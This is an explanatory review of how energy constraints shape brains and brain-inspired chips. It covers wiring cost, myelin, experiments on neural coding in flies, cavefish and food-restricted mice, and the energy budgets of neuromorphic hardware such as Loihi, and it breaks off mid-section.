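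Kaiser and Hilgetag's worm figures probably overstate the waste, because they counted a separate wire for every connection, whereas a real fibre can form many synapses along its length. To test whether not knowing the synapses' locations affected the result, they shifted the neurons at random along the body, typically by up to a tenth of its length. The possible saving remained almost as large, but this test still counted a separate wire for every connection.

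The layouts are far from random, however. Every random rearrangement of the macaque areas that Kaiser and Hilgetag sampled needed at least 14% more wire than the real layout, while the best arrangement they found needed 32% less. *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* reports that placement was also suboptimal in all 280 people tested.

### Why long connections exist

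In their second comparison, Kaiser and Hilgetag kept the components in place and changed the connections instead. They joined the nearest pairs until the network had as many connections as the original. This cut the total length by up to 90%, but signals needed significantly more steps to travel between components. In the real macaque cortex, where no two areas are more than 69 mm apart, more than a tenth of the connections span over 40 mm. Some run directly between the back and front of the brain, whereas the rewired network needed a chain of short links to connect them.

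Six neurons in a row, each linked to the next, illustrate the exchange. The five links have a total length of 5, and a signal from one end to the other takes five steps. Adding a link between the two ends doubles the total length to 10 but reduces the longest route to three steps. Network researchers often measure the benefit as global efficiency:

$$E = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{1}{d_{ij}}$$

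*N* is the number of neurons and $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps on the shortest route from *i* to *j*. *E* is 1 when every neuron has a direct link to every other. The extra link raises *E* from 0.58 to 0.67. According to Bullmore's lecture *Brain Networks* (2011), the worm's network reaches 40% of maximum efficiency for only 4% of maximum connection cost.

Fewer steps mean less delay, less accumulated noise and fewer synapses where a signal can fail. They can also save energy. By the revised rodent figures in the previous section, a spike uses about 24 million ATP per centimetre of thin, bare axon, while a relay neuron uses about 450 million for one spike and its synaptic effects. The same energy would carry a spike along 18 cm of axon, which is much longer than a rat's brain. This comparison leaves out the energy the long axon uses at rest, and relay neurons usually do more than pass signals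 on. Still, the layout with the least wire may not use the least energy.

Short paths explain why brains have long connections, but not why their components are so far from the positions that would minimize wiring. Rearranging the components leaves the number of steps unchanged, as in the toy case, so the 32% and 48% savings would not lengthen any path. Kaiser and Hilgetag's discussion does not separate these two questions. Their evidence that brains are adapted for short paths is also weaker than it seems. Real path lengths were close to the minimum, but so were those of randomly wired networks, which scored 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from the shortest achievable average (0) to the longest (1). Unlike real brains, randomly wired networks do not have mostly short connections.

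A better explanation of the worm's layout is that some neurons have to be near particular parts of the body. In *Optimally wired subnetwork determines neuroanatomy of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja (2007) studied the wires that connect neurons to sense organs and muscles. These are only 15% of the connections, but their layout is close to optimal. A neuron that controls a tail muscle may be well placed even if it is far from its partners in the head.

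Most researchers now think brains trade wiring cost against efficient communication. *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs* tested this by building artificial macaque and worm networks that minimised a weighted combination of wiring length and processing steps. Over a broad range of weights, the artificial networks had modules (tightly linked groups) like those in the real networks. At some weights, hubs (components with unusually many connections) also appeared close to their real positions. Wiring cost alone works less well, and *Wiring cost and topological participation of the mouse brain connectome (2015)* found hubs in the mouse brain that minimising it could not explain.

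A trade-off with an adjustable weight can fit many networks that neither goal would fit alone. A harder test is whether an artificial network can beat the real one on every goal at once, which would be impossible if the brain had reached the best possible compromise. *Trade-offs among cost, integration, and segregation in the human connectome* added a third goal, segregation, the degree to which a network divides into specialised groups. Its artificial networks resembled human ones but outperformed them on all three goals. Either human brains fall short of the best compromise, or the models omit something important, such as the constraints of growth. Trade-off models can also leave out differences in cells and circuits between cortical areas. The model in *Features of spatial and functional segregation and integration of the primate connectome* treats the areas as identical, as the paper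 acknowledges.

### What myelin saves and costs

Most long connections in the brain run through white matter, which gets its pale colour from myelin. This fatty sheath is made by support cells called oligodendrocytes, which wrap it around axons in many layers, leaving short gaps where sodium enters. The stacked membranes store much less charge than a single one. For an axon 0.77 micrometres thick, six wraps cut the charge needed for a spike more than tenfold and make the spike travel faster.

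White matter uses only about a third as much energy as grey matter. Harris and Attwell showed that this is mainly because it has few synapses, rather than because of myelin. They calculated energy budgets for the optic nerve of a 12-day-old rat, in which 10% of the axons have myelin, and for the adult nerve, in which all of them do. The table gives shares of total energy for both nerves and their corrected figures for grey matter.

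| Process | Grey matter, % | Young optic nerve, % | Adult optic nerve, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 17 | 7 | 0.4 |
| Synapses | 43 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Resting potentials | 15 | 30 | 44 |
| Upkeep | 25 | 62 | 56 |

The predicted totals are 40% and 45% of the grey-matter total, somewhat above the measured 35%. The upkeep figures are again based on the assumption that white matter needs as much upkeep per unit of volume as grey matter.

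Myelin takes a lot of energy to make, about 3.3 × 10²³ ATP per gram. Nearly all of this is for its fats, because the total includes the energy their ingredients could have supplied as fuel. An axon must carry 15 to 23 million spikes, depending on its thickness, before its myelin has saved as much energy as it took to make. At the firing rates of the optic nerve, that takes one to two months.

The oligodendrocyte also has to maintain its own resting potential. Harris and Attwell estimate that this uses about 340 million ATP per second, or 24 million for each of the cell's 14 sheaths. A sheath on an average axon saves about 2 million ATP per spike, so it saves energy overall only if the axon fires more than about 12 times per second. Optic nerve axons average 4.3 spikes per second, and only the thickest fire fast enough. Other published measurements of oligodendrocytes would raise the threshold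 to 52 or 71 spikes per second.

This contradicts the common assumption that myelin is an energy-saving adaptation, which still appears in a later review, *Oligodendrocytes, BK channels and the preservation of myelin*. The disagreement depends partly on whether one compares axons of equal diameter, as Harris and Attwell did, or axons of equal conduction speed. A bare axon that conducted as fast as a myelinated one would have to be much thicker and would use far more energy. Myelin therefore saves energy at a given speed, even if it usually increases the energy use of an axon of a given diameter.

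*From BBB to PPP* notes that oligodendrocytes need much less energy than neurons, which is compatible with this result. The 340 million ATP per second is only about 15% of what a rodent cortical neuron uses for signalling in the revised budget. A newer paper, *Oligodendroglial fatty acid metabolism as a central nervous system energy reserve*, found that when glucose is low in optic nerves from young mice, oligodendrocytes break down fats, which helps to fuel the axons. This kept the axons spiking, though not at high frequencies. Some of the energy spent on making fats can therefore be recovered in a shortage, and Harris and Attwell's calculation does not include this recovery.

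### How much of wiring economy is about energy

The placement studies measured distance, and a shorter fibre saves material, space, time and energy together, so a layout with little wire does not show which of these savings influenced evolution. About a century ago, the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed that neurons' shapes follow laws that conserve "time, space, and material", but he did not include energy.

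Researchers have accurately predicted some features of the brain's wiring without considering energy. Axons and dendrites fill about 60% of grey matter. In *Wiring optimization in the brain*, Chklovskii and Stevens calculated that about 60% wire would allow the most synapses per neuron. Laughlin and Sejnowski describe a different analysis, in which the same proportion minimises local delays. It balances the shorter distances that thinner fibres allow against their slower conduction.

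The argument that short wiring saves energy has also weakened since Laughlin and Sejnowski wrote that sending spikes along axons uses more than a third of grey matter's energy. In the revised budget that share is 16%. Synapses use the largest share, and their energy use does not depend on the length of the axons leading to them. The energy used for resting potentials and upkeep does depend partly on fibre length, so energy remains a reason to keep fibres short.

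Shorter wiring would save energy, but a rough calculation suggests that it would save proportionally twice as much space. White matter makes up about half of the human brain and uses about a third as much energy as grey matter, so it accounts for roughly a quarter of the brain's consumption. If a human brain could shorten its long fibres by 32%, the macaque figure, and white matter's volume and energy use fell in proportion, the brain would be 16% smaller and use 8% less energy, a worthwhile saving of about 1.4 watts.

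Myelin is a rare case in which the space, energy and time that wiring takes do not all change in the same direction. At a fixed axon diameter, it increases the fibre's cross-section by about half and, at typical firing rates in the optic nerve, increases energy use. It also makes signals travel much faster, which Harris and Attwell think was the main reason it evolved. Short wires would be an advantage even if energy were unlimited, so wiring economy is weak evidence that an energy constraint shaped the brain. Low firing rates may offer better evidence, because firing less often saves energy but not space.

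## Evidence that energy shaped neural coding

Two claims about energy and neural coding are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other. The evolutionary claim is that natural selection favoured neural codes that use less energy. The regulation claim is that an animal's neurons change how they code when its energy supply changes. A species might have an economical code that it cannot adjust in a famine, or a code that evolved for other reasons but uses less energy when food runs short.

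### What each claim needs

Researchers can test the regulation claim directly by reducing an animal's food, comparing its neurons with those of well-fed animals, and checking whether any difference reverses when the food is restored.

The claim that energy shaped the evolution of neural coding depends largely on comparisons between species, because nobody can rerun evolution. If energy mattered, better signalling should use more energy, since otherwise selection would have had no trade-off to act on. Animals that are short of food, or that gain little from a particular sense, should also have neurons that use less energy than those of their relatives. Even if they do, another trait that varies with energy use, such as body size, might explain the difference.

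Many arguments that energy shaped the evolution of neural coding rest on a match with a calculated optimum. A theorist works out which code would carry the most information per unit of energy and finds that real neurons come close to it. The match shows that the code is efficient, but not how it came about. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin raised this objection to evolutionary explanations in general. They complained that biologists divided organisms into separate traits, assumed that selection had optimised each one, and looked for another adaptive story whenever one failed. Their best-known example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces that appear wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. The spaces are a by-product of the arches, although the mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the arches around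 the mosaics.

A low firing rate could also be a by-product of selection for something other than energy efficiency. Suppose a model predicts that neurons carry the most information per ATP molecule at five spikes per second, and recordings show that rate. Energy might explain it, but sparse activity might also have been favoured because it helps store memories. The match is weaker evidence if the theorist chose what to optimise after seeing the data. A trait can also become common without giving any advantage, through genetic drift, which is random change in how common gene variants are.

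Energy may still have shaped neural coding, but a good test must be able to give different results depending on whether it did.

### Information costs more in faster eyes

Some of the best measurements of how much energy better signalling takes come from fly eyes. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, compared one type of light-detecting cell in two small fruit fly species and in a blowfly and a flesh fly, which are larger and fly faster. The voltage in these cells varies smoothly with the light, without spikes, so the results concern the energy needed to carry information in general and are not direct evidence about firing rates.

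To measure information, Niven and colleagues put a fine electrode into a photoreceptor and repeatedly showed the eye the same randomly flickering light. The average response is the signal, and whatever differs between repeats is noise. Shannon's formula then gives the information rate in bits per second, where one bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options:

$$I = \int \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S(f)}{N(f)}\right) df$$

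*S* and *N* are the power of the signal and the noise at each flicker frequency *f*. A cell transmits more information if its signal is stronger relative to the noise or if it can follow faster flicker. To make sure the cells received equal amounts of light, the researchers first counted each cell's responses to single photons in near darkness.

A photoreceptor's energy use can be estimated from the voltage and electrical resistance of its membrane. At a given voltage, halving the resistance doubles the ATP use, because the sodium-potassium pump must move twice as many ions. For a blowfly photoreceptor in bright light, this method gave 7 billion ATP per second, close to the 6.5 billion that other researchers had derived from the retina's oxygen consumption.

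| Species | Highest information rate measured (bits per second) | Energy per bit at equal information rates, relative to *D. melanogaster* |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster* | 197 | 1 |
| Fruit fly, *Drosophila virilis* | 512 | about 3 |
| Blowfly, *Calliphora vicina* | 955 | about 10 |
| Flesh fly, *Sarcophaga carnaria* | 1,130 | about 10 |

Between the fly photoreceptors with the lowest and highest maximum information rates, the rate rises about fivefold and energy use about 25-fold. At these maximum rates, photoreceptors in the large flies therefore use about five times as much energy per bit. When the cells transmit at equal rates, the difference is tenfold, because a large photoreceptor uses a lot of energy even when it transmits little. In darkness, a blowfly photoreceptor uses about 2 billion ATP molecules per second, twenty times as much as one in *D. melanogaster*.

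Niven and colleagues estimate that a photoreceptor's total energy use grows as the 1.7th power of its highest information rate. A photoreceptor with twice the highest rate would use about 3.2 times as much energy, or 1.6 times as much per bit. They call the exponent preliminary because it comes from only four species. These species are also not fully independent, since two are closely related fruit flies that may share features through common descent.

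A photoreceptor with more capacity than the animal needs wastes a lot of energy. Selection could act on that waste, but the comparison between species does not show that it did. Fruit fly photoreceptors might have low information rates simply because the eye is tiny, which leaves less room for the folds of light-catching membrane that make the signal cleaner. In male blowflies, however, photoreceptors that face forward have better optics and higher information rates than those that face sideways or backwards. Body size and diet cannot explain a difference within the same eye. We would expect this difference if capacity used a lot of energy and evolved only where the optics were good enough to make it useful.

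Spiking neurons show similar diminishing returns. *The Natural Variation of a Neural Code* compared H1, a neuron that processes visual information, in blowflies and flesh flies. The blowfly neurons fired about 45% faster but carried only 20% more information, so each spike carried about 17% less. Flesh flies kept in different visual surroundings did not differ, which suggests that visual experience did not cause the difference between the two families. But the flesh fly's photoreceptors transmitted at least as much information as the blowfly's. If flesh flies evolved an economical H1 because they had less energy to spare, it is unclear why their photoreceptors show no such economy.

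### Eyes in the dark

Cave animals offer a different test, because they no longer benefit from vision. The Mexican tetra, a small river fish, has surface populations with eyes and cave populations without them. *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2015) estimates how much energy the surface form uses for its eyes and optic tectum, a brain region that processes signals from the eyes. Vision accounted for 15% of resting metabolism in a 1-gram fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, whose eyes and brain were smaller relative to its body. A young fish in a dark cave with little food could therefore save a good deal of energy by having no eyes.

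It is less clear that the caves were short of food. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* reports that few studies have checked, and that Breder, who had observed these fish extensively in caves, doubted that food was scarce. Conditions may have been different when the fish first became isolated. Their metabolism suggests a history of pressure to save energy. *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2014) found that cavefish from one cave lacked the daily rise in metabolism seen in surface fish. When both forms swam at the same speed, each in its natural light conditions, the cavefish used 27% less energy.

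Other explanations for eye loss do not involve energy. Darwin attributed it to disuse, and later biologists proposed that mutations that damage eyes accumulate in the dark because they do no harm there. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* notes that this neutral explanation prevailed until genetic and developmental studies began to favour selection. It proposes that the evolution of a useful behaviour, and of the sense organs behind it, promoted eye loss, which would make the loss partly a side effect.

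Weakly electric fish complicate the energy explanation further. They sense their surroundings with an electric field that can use up to a quarter of their energy. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* found that an eyeless cave population produced stronger fields, on average, than surface fish nearby. The paper infers that the cave has enough food and that the eyes disappeared through neutral change. But even a population short of food could lose its useless eyes and keep its electric sense, which it relies on in the dark. Still, the case shows that high energy use alone does not predict which organs will disappear.

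Even if energy explained eye loss in every cavefish, this would show only that selection can remove neural tissue that uses a lot of energy and is no longer useful. It would not show that selection also tuned the firing rates of the remaining tissue. The small brain of *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats that lived on a Mediterranean island, does not show this either. According to Niven and colleagues, its brain was half the size of those of similar animals of comparable weight. Limited food and fewer predators on the island may both have contributed to the reduction.

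### Energy per neuron in mammals

A comparison of mammals bears more directly on firing rates. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, divided the glucose use of whole brains by their number of neurons in the mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human. The number of neurons varied 1,213-fold, but glucose use per neuron varied only 1.4-fold, with humans near the middle of the range. On this account, the human brain uses such a large share of the body's energy simply because it has so many neurons.

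Herculano-Houzel used neuron density as a proxy for neuron size. Density varied threefold between species, but energy use per neuron did not vary with it. A larger neuron uses more energy both at rest and for each spike. If it has no more energy available than a small one, it must reduce its energy use in some way, such as by firing less often. This fits Lennie's low estimate of the firing rate that the human cortex can sustain.

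Her study did not measure firing rates, however, and the whole-brain average hides large differences. About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and a cortical neuron uses about 17 times as much energy as a cerebellar one. Energy use per neuron also varies more between species in the cortex, where the standard deviation is about a third of the mean, compared with 13% for the whole brain.

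A constant figure also does not show that a limit on energy produced it. Light bulbs of the same type use about the same power in a cottage and a mansion because they do the same job, even if the mansion's supply could support brighter ones. Neurons might likewise use similar amounts of energy because they do similar work. A better reason to expect selection on energy use is that energy use rises faster with brain size than with body size. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* calculates that a brain a hundred times larger uses about 50 times as much energy, while a body a hundred times larger uses only about 31 times as much.

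In each of these comparisons, the effect of energy can't be separated from that of size, ancestry or way of life. Experiments on food supply can separate them, but only for the regulation claim.

### Mice on short rations

Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, tested the regulation claim in adult male mice. Over two to three weeks, they brought one group down to 85% of its normal body weight while a control group ate freely. In the main experiments, all the mice ate until they were full before the recordings, so the results reflect weeks of scarcity rather than hunger on the day.

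The researchers recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex while the mice, awake with their heads held still, watched films of natural scenes. Excitatory synaptic currents and the calculated ATP needed to pump the sodium back out were both 29% smaller in the food-restricted mice. The neurons' average firing rate and the shape of their spikes did not change, so the ATP used for spiking stayed the same.

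To check that ATP use had fallen, Padamsey and colleagues blocked ATP production in the visual cortex and tracked the remaining ATP with a fluorescent sensor. While the mice watched a film, ATP levels fell more slowly in the food-restricted group. Tests on brain slices traced the reduction in ATP use to AMPA receptors, which carry much of the fast excitatory current at glutamate synapses. In food-restricted mice, the conductance of a single receptor channel was 37% lower, so it passed less current at a given voltage. The number of channels that opened and the release of transmitter showed no clear change.

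The underfed mice reduced the energy used per vesicle, *V* in the earlier budget formula $P = R + f(A + npV)$, but did not change their firing rate, *f*. By the revised rodent figures, a 29% cut in the postsynaptic part of *V* saves as much energy as an 18% fall in firing rate, so the mice could have made a similar saving by firing less.

### How the firing rate stayed the same

Smaller synaptic currents would normally make neurons reach their threshold less often, but two changes in the food-restricted mice compensated for this. One was a 22% rise in input resistance, which determines how far a given current moves the membrane voltage. By Ohm's law, voltage change is current times resistance, so 71% of the normal current across 122% of the normal resistance should produce about 87% of the normal voltage change. The measured change was 83%.

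The other was a depolarisation, a rise of 6 to 7 mV in the resting potential that brought it closer to the threshold. If the threshold had been 38 mV above rest, a shift of 6.5 mV would have shortened the distance by 17%, just enough to make up for inputs 17% weaker. In the recordings, the average response as a fraction of the distance to threshold was the same in both groups.

These adjustments did not use up the energy saved at the synapses. Higher resistance reduces the leak of ions at rest, but a less negative resting potential takes more energy to maintain. Padamsey and colleagues calculated that the two effects roughly cancelled, leaving resting consumption at about 500 million ATP molecules per second in both groups.

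### What the mice lost

Food restriction made the neurons less selective for the angle of an edge. Their tuning curves, which plot how strongly a neuron responds to edges at each angle, became 32% broader, so the neurons fired more readily for edges away from their preferred angle.

Noise explains much of the change. Membrane voltage varies between presentations of the same stimulus, and this seems to be partly because channels open and close at random. A higher input resistance makes these fluctuations larger, and a resting potential closer to threshold lets more of them trigger spikes. In a simulated neuron, the higher resistance alone raised the variability by 16%, the shifted resting potential alone by 39%, and both together by 62%. Weak inputs therefore caused more spikes than before. Strong inputs caused fewer, for reasons that are still uncertain, and the average firing rate stayed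 the same.

The food-restricted mice retained coarse vision. A computer program could use the activity of many neurons at once to tell outdoor scenes from scenes of the home cage equally well in both groups. It did worse with the food-restricted mice when it had to identify one scene among 58 from the same environment.

The behaviour of the mice also suggested that food restriction made their vision less precise. The mice swam towards one of two striped patterns to find a hidden platform, and the researchers gradually reduced the difference between the stripes' angles. The groups performed equally well at a difference of 10 degrees. The food-restricted mice did significantly worse at 7.5 degrees, but the difference between the groups was not significant at 5 degrees. The evidence for impaired behaviour therefore comes mainly from one angle, although a moderate loss of precision should show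 most clearly when a task is neither easy nor nearly impossible.

The loss of precision was evidently a response to low leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to the body's fat, rather than a malfunction caused by too little ATP at the time of recording. After a meal, the food-restricted mice had blood glucose similar to that of the controls, but their tuning curves stayed broad. The curves narrowed again once the mice had eaten freely for several days and regained their weight. Ten days of added leptin restored both the tuning and the identification of similar scenes in mice whose food was still restricted.

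Food scarcity thus reduced coding precision in these mice without changing the firing rate, so spike counts alone would not have revealed the energy saving. This counts against a simple version of the energy explanation, in which less food means fewer spikes. An energy limit may still have set the firing rate over evolutionary time, with other mechanisms now holding it steady.

The effect may also depend on how severe the shortage is. Padamsey and colleagues cite a study of rats on a milder diet, which slowed their weight gain without making them lose weight. These rats' visual cortex adapted more readily than usual.

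### A weaker effect in females

The 2022 experiments used only male mice. In *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2023) put female mice through the same weight loss and compared them with the male data, much of which came from the 2022 study. The table shows how food-restricted mice differed from controls of the same sex.

| Measure | Males | Females |
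|---|---|---|
| Body weight | −15% | −15% |
| Daily food intake | −27% | −39% |
| Leptin in the blood | −72% | −28%, not significant |
| Time for ATP to fall by half | +24% | +12%, not significant |
| Orientation selectivity | −27% | −13%, not significant |

The word "resilience" in the title overstates the data. On both brain measures, the change in females was about half that in males, and the study was too small to test directly whether the sexes differed. A statistical analysis of ten measures found reasonable support for no effect in females on only three. A peer reviewer also noted that Padamsey's paper had no behavioural evidence on how well underfed females see.

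Leptin may plausibly explain why the effect was weaker in females. They lost the same share of their weight as males but kept more of their leptin, so the fall in leptin that triggers the change in males was largely missing. Their cortex might respond just as strongly if their leptin fell as far. Comparing the sexes at equal leptin levels, rather than equal weight loss, would test this.

### Does saving energy help an animal survive?

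The energy saving in male mice looks small compared with the food shortage that caused it. If ATP takes 24% longer to fall by half, consumption is about 19% lower. Herculano-Houzel estimates that the brain uses 2 to 10% of the body's energy in vertebrates other than humans. Even if a mouse's whole brain used 19% less energy, the animal would save at most about 2% of its total, while its food had fallen by 27%. A 2% saving might still matter in a long famine, but nobody has shown that underfed mice with less precise vision live longer than underfed mice whose vision stays precise.

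Padamsey and colleagues cite experiments in which starvation shut down the neural pathways that fruit flies need to form long-term memories. When the experimenters switched the pathways back on, the starving flies could form these memories again, but fewer survived. Because the experimenters changed the pathways themselves, this is stronger evidence of a survival benefit than a match with a calculated optimum. But the experiments concern memory formation, not how neurons represent what an animal sees. The closest insect case that Padamsey and colleagues cite for vision is the blowfly, in which starvation weakened the responses of certain visual neurons during movement.

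### A model of the underfed cortex

Models of efficient coding calculate which neural code carries the most information within a given limit. Earlier ones often used the firing rate as a stand-in for energy use, and so could not explain how mice saved energy while firing as much as before. Hung, Schwartz and colleagues (2025), in *Homeostatic Adaptation of Optimal Population Codes under Metabolic Stress*, built a model that can. It describes each tuning curve by its height *g* and its width 1/*d*. The precision of the whole population, measured as Fisher information, is roughly

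$$FI \approx \frac{g\,d^2}{\eta}$$

where *η* is the noise, which increases as energy falls. Tall, narrow curves and low noise make similar stimuli easier to tell apart.

The model holds each neuron's average firing rate constant, and the optimal curves are those that convey the most information within an energy limit *E*. For these curves, *g* and *d* are both proportional to *E*. If *E* falls by 24%, the curves become 24% lower and 32% wider, so the area under them and the average firing rate stay the same. Fisher information (*FI*) falls to about 43% of its original value even before the extra noise is counted. The smallest difference the population can detect is proportional to one over the square root of *FI*, so it grows by about half.

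The 32% matches the broadening in the mice exactly because Hung and colleagues fitted the model to it. *E* is a linear function of ATP use, and they chose one of its parameters so that a 29% cut in ATP would widen the curves by 32%. If *E* were proportional to ATP use, the same cut would widen them by 41%. The 29% is also the saving on excitatory currents alone, whereas the energy in the model includes spikes and the resting potential, which used no less ATP in the underfed mice. The model also assumes that the firing rate stays constant, so the constant rate cannot count as a successful prediction.

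An older model that limits the average firing rate can reproduce the lower peak of the curves only if the neurons fire 24% less, and one that fixes the maximum firing rate can reproduce the wider curves only if they fire 32% more. Neurons in the mice showed neither change, so a limit on spikes does not represent a limit on ATP well.

Hung and colleagues also make a prediction that does not depend on the fitted figures. A less negative resting potential reduces the energy a neuron uses for signals but increases the energy it uses at rest. When food is short, neurons that receive few signals should therefore stay close to −75 mV, while those that receive many should shift. Researchers can test this by recording from both types in fed and underfed animals. Equal shifts in both types would be evidence against the model.

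## How spiking chips save energy

Neurons in the underfed mice from the previous section saved energy by reducing their synaptic currents while firing as often as before. Designers of spiking chips mostly try to reduce the number of spikes instead, because each spike triggers messages, memory reads and additions. The energy saved depends on how much those steps use and how efficiently a conventional chip could do the same job.

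### Mead's estimate

In 1990 the Caltech engineer Carver Mead argued in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* that brain-like chips could save energy. A microprocessor of the time performed about 10 million operations per second on one watt, or 10⁻⁷ joules per operation. Mead estimated that the brain's synapses receive about 10¹⁶ spikes per second on a few watts, or about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per spike. By this count the brain was a billion times more efficient, and he expected even the best future silicon to remain ten million times less efficient than the brain.

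The gap now looks much smaller, partly because Mead assumed that the average synapse receives ten spikes per second. Lennie's figures for the human neocortex imply that about 5 × 10¹³ spikes arrive at synapses per second on 3.6 watts. That is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per arriving spike, 700 times Mead's estimate. Silicon has also passed the efficiency limit he foresaw. The H100, a graphics processor (GPU) used for AI, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² arithmetic operations per joule, according to Epoch AI's summary of *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). One multiplication and one addition together use 1.4 × 10⁻¹² joules, about 20 times what the cortex uses per arriving spike. The comparison is loose, since a synapse does more than multiply two numbers. Still, Stanford's *Our Technology* credits Mead with correctly predicting a ten-million-fold gap, and that gap does not hold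 for this kind of arithmetic.

Mead's account of where the energy goes has held up better. Switching one transistor used only a millionth of the energy of a digital operation. He attributed a factor of 100 of this difference to the wires, which hold far more charge than the transistors they connect, and a factor of 10,000 to the number of transistors that switch in one operation.

Shorter wires would recover much of the first factor. Mead wanted algorithms in which each part of the chip works on data stored nearby, and reported that digital chips of this kind had already cut power use by a factor of 10 to 100. In a later article, Mead raised the estimate of the possible saving to a factor of 1,000, and noted that sending a signal off the chip uses at least 1,000 times as much energy as sending one within it.

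To recover the other factor, he proposed analog circuits, which compute with continuous currents and voltages instead of ones and zeros. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so the circuit needs no transistors for addition. The current through a transistor rises exponentially with voltage, as does the current through a population of membrane channels. Mead's group used such circuits to build an artificial retina, in which each pixel compares the light it receives with a weighted average of its neighbours' light. A grid of resistors computes the average. The retina used about 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, 10,000 times less than digital circuits made with the same technology.

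A serious weakness of analog circuits is that no two transistors are identical. The early retina produced a random pattern under perfectly even light, so the group had to add a way for each pixel to correct itself. *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi* (Davies, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes the analog chips of the following decades as extremely difficult to work with, because they were small, lacked software and often behaved unpredictably. The retina's main commercial descendant is the event-based camera, which at least five companies were bringing to market by 2021. IBM's TrueNorth, a digital chip with a million units that can run on 70 milliwatts, showed that low power does not require analog circuits.

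### The route of one spike

Loihi, a digital research chip that Intel introduced in 2018, has 128 small processors called cores. Each core has 1,024 units, 128 kilobytes of memory for their connections and 20 kilobytes for routing tables. The chip works in time steps that often represent one millisecond each.

Suppose one of the chip's units has 1,000 connections to units in four other cores. When the unit's running value *v* reaches the threshold, its core looks up where the targets are and sends each of the four cores a 32-bit message, most of which is an address. The chip's network passes the messages from core to core. Each receiving core uses the address to find the connections, reads their weights from its own memory, and adds the weights to the target units' running values. If a connection has a delay, the core adds its weight several steps later. In a talk, Davies (2018) named the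 parts of a core that do this work after their counterparts in a neuron, using labels such as "dendrite accumulation" and "axon fanout".

Conventional processors have a clock, a regular signal that synchronizes their circuits and uses power even when the circuits are idle. Loihi's circuits have no clock, and each one runs only when a neighbouring circuit sends it data. The cores still need to synchronize their time steps, which they do by exchanging a special kind of message.

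The energy that such a chip uses over *T* time steps is roughly

$$E = P_{leak}\,t + N\,T\,E_{state} + S\,\big(m\,h\,E_{hop} + k\,(E_{read} + E_{add})\big)$$

Here $P_{leak}$ is the power that leaks through the transistors, *t* is the running time, *N* is the number of units, and $E_{state}$ is the energy to update one unit's value. *S* is the number of spikes. Each spike sends *m* messages over *h* hops between cores and reaches *k* connections. The equation has much the same form as the brain's energy budget, with resting energy plus energy for every spike. Only the part multiplied by *S* shrinks when the units fire less.

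In that part, the addition uses by far the least energy. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) lists the following energies for 16-bit whole numbers on chips made with a 45-nanometre process. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Relative to an addition |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.18 | 1 |
| Multiplication | 0.62 | 3.4 |
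| Access to a small on-chip memory (4,000 words) | 8 | 44 |
| Access to a larger on-chip memory (32,000 words) | 11 | 61 |
| Access to memory on a separate chip | 640 | 3,556 |

A chip can use much more energy moving data than computing with it. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, sending one bit across a whole chip takes about 0.6 picojoules, so sending a 16-bit number takes nearly 10. The floating-point operation that uses the number takes only about 0.15 picojoules. This is why Loihi stores weights in the cores that use them.

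Leakage is harder to avoid. The same paper puts it at about 10⁻¹⁸ joules per transistor every 100 trillionths of a second. A billion transistors leaking at that rate would use 10 watts even if no unit ever fired, so a low-power chip needs transistors that leak far less. Slow chips also leak for longer during each task. Many comparisons still leave leakage out, including the one in *Sustainable AI* (2025).

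### Distance on a chip and in a brain

Mead also worked out how a large network could avoid filling up with wire. Suppose that each neuron has *p*(*L*) wires of length *L*, all of the same width *W*. The wire belonging to one neuron then covers an area of

$$A = \int_1^{L_{max}} W\,L\,p(L)\,dL$$

If *p*(*L*) falls as 1/*L*², the area grows only as the logarithm of the network's width, so each tenfold widening adds the same amount of wire per neuron. If *p*(*L*) falls as 1/*L*, a tenfold widening needs about ten times as much wire per neuron, and the wires soon crowd out everything else. Mead concluded that the number of connections in a brain must fall at least as fast as the inverse square of their length. Because this argument is about space, it supports the earlier conclusion that short wiring would be an advantage even if energy use didn't matter.

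Connections on the Loihi chip share the network between cores, while each axon in the brain is a separate wire. A long connection on Loihi therefore uses no more energy than a short one until a spike travels along it.

Keeping memory close limits how much of it a chip can have. Davies (2019) gives Loihi's capacity as 128 million synapses, which leaves about one bit of memory for each. With 8-bit weights, the chip would hold about 16 million synapses. Larger networks have to spread over several chips, and the links between chips carry about one-thirtieth as much data as those within a chip. Davies and colleagues found that congestion on these links often slowed large networks dramatically.

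### A layer with a million synapses

A conventional network layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a total. Engineers call this pair of steps a multiply-accumulate. A layer with a million synapses performs a million of them for each image or other input. A spiking layer needs no multiplication, because a spike is either there or not, and it adds a weight only when a spike arrives:

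$$\text{additions} = \text{synapses} \times \text{fraction of inputs active per step} \times \text{time steps}$$

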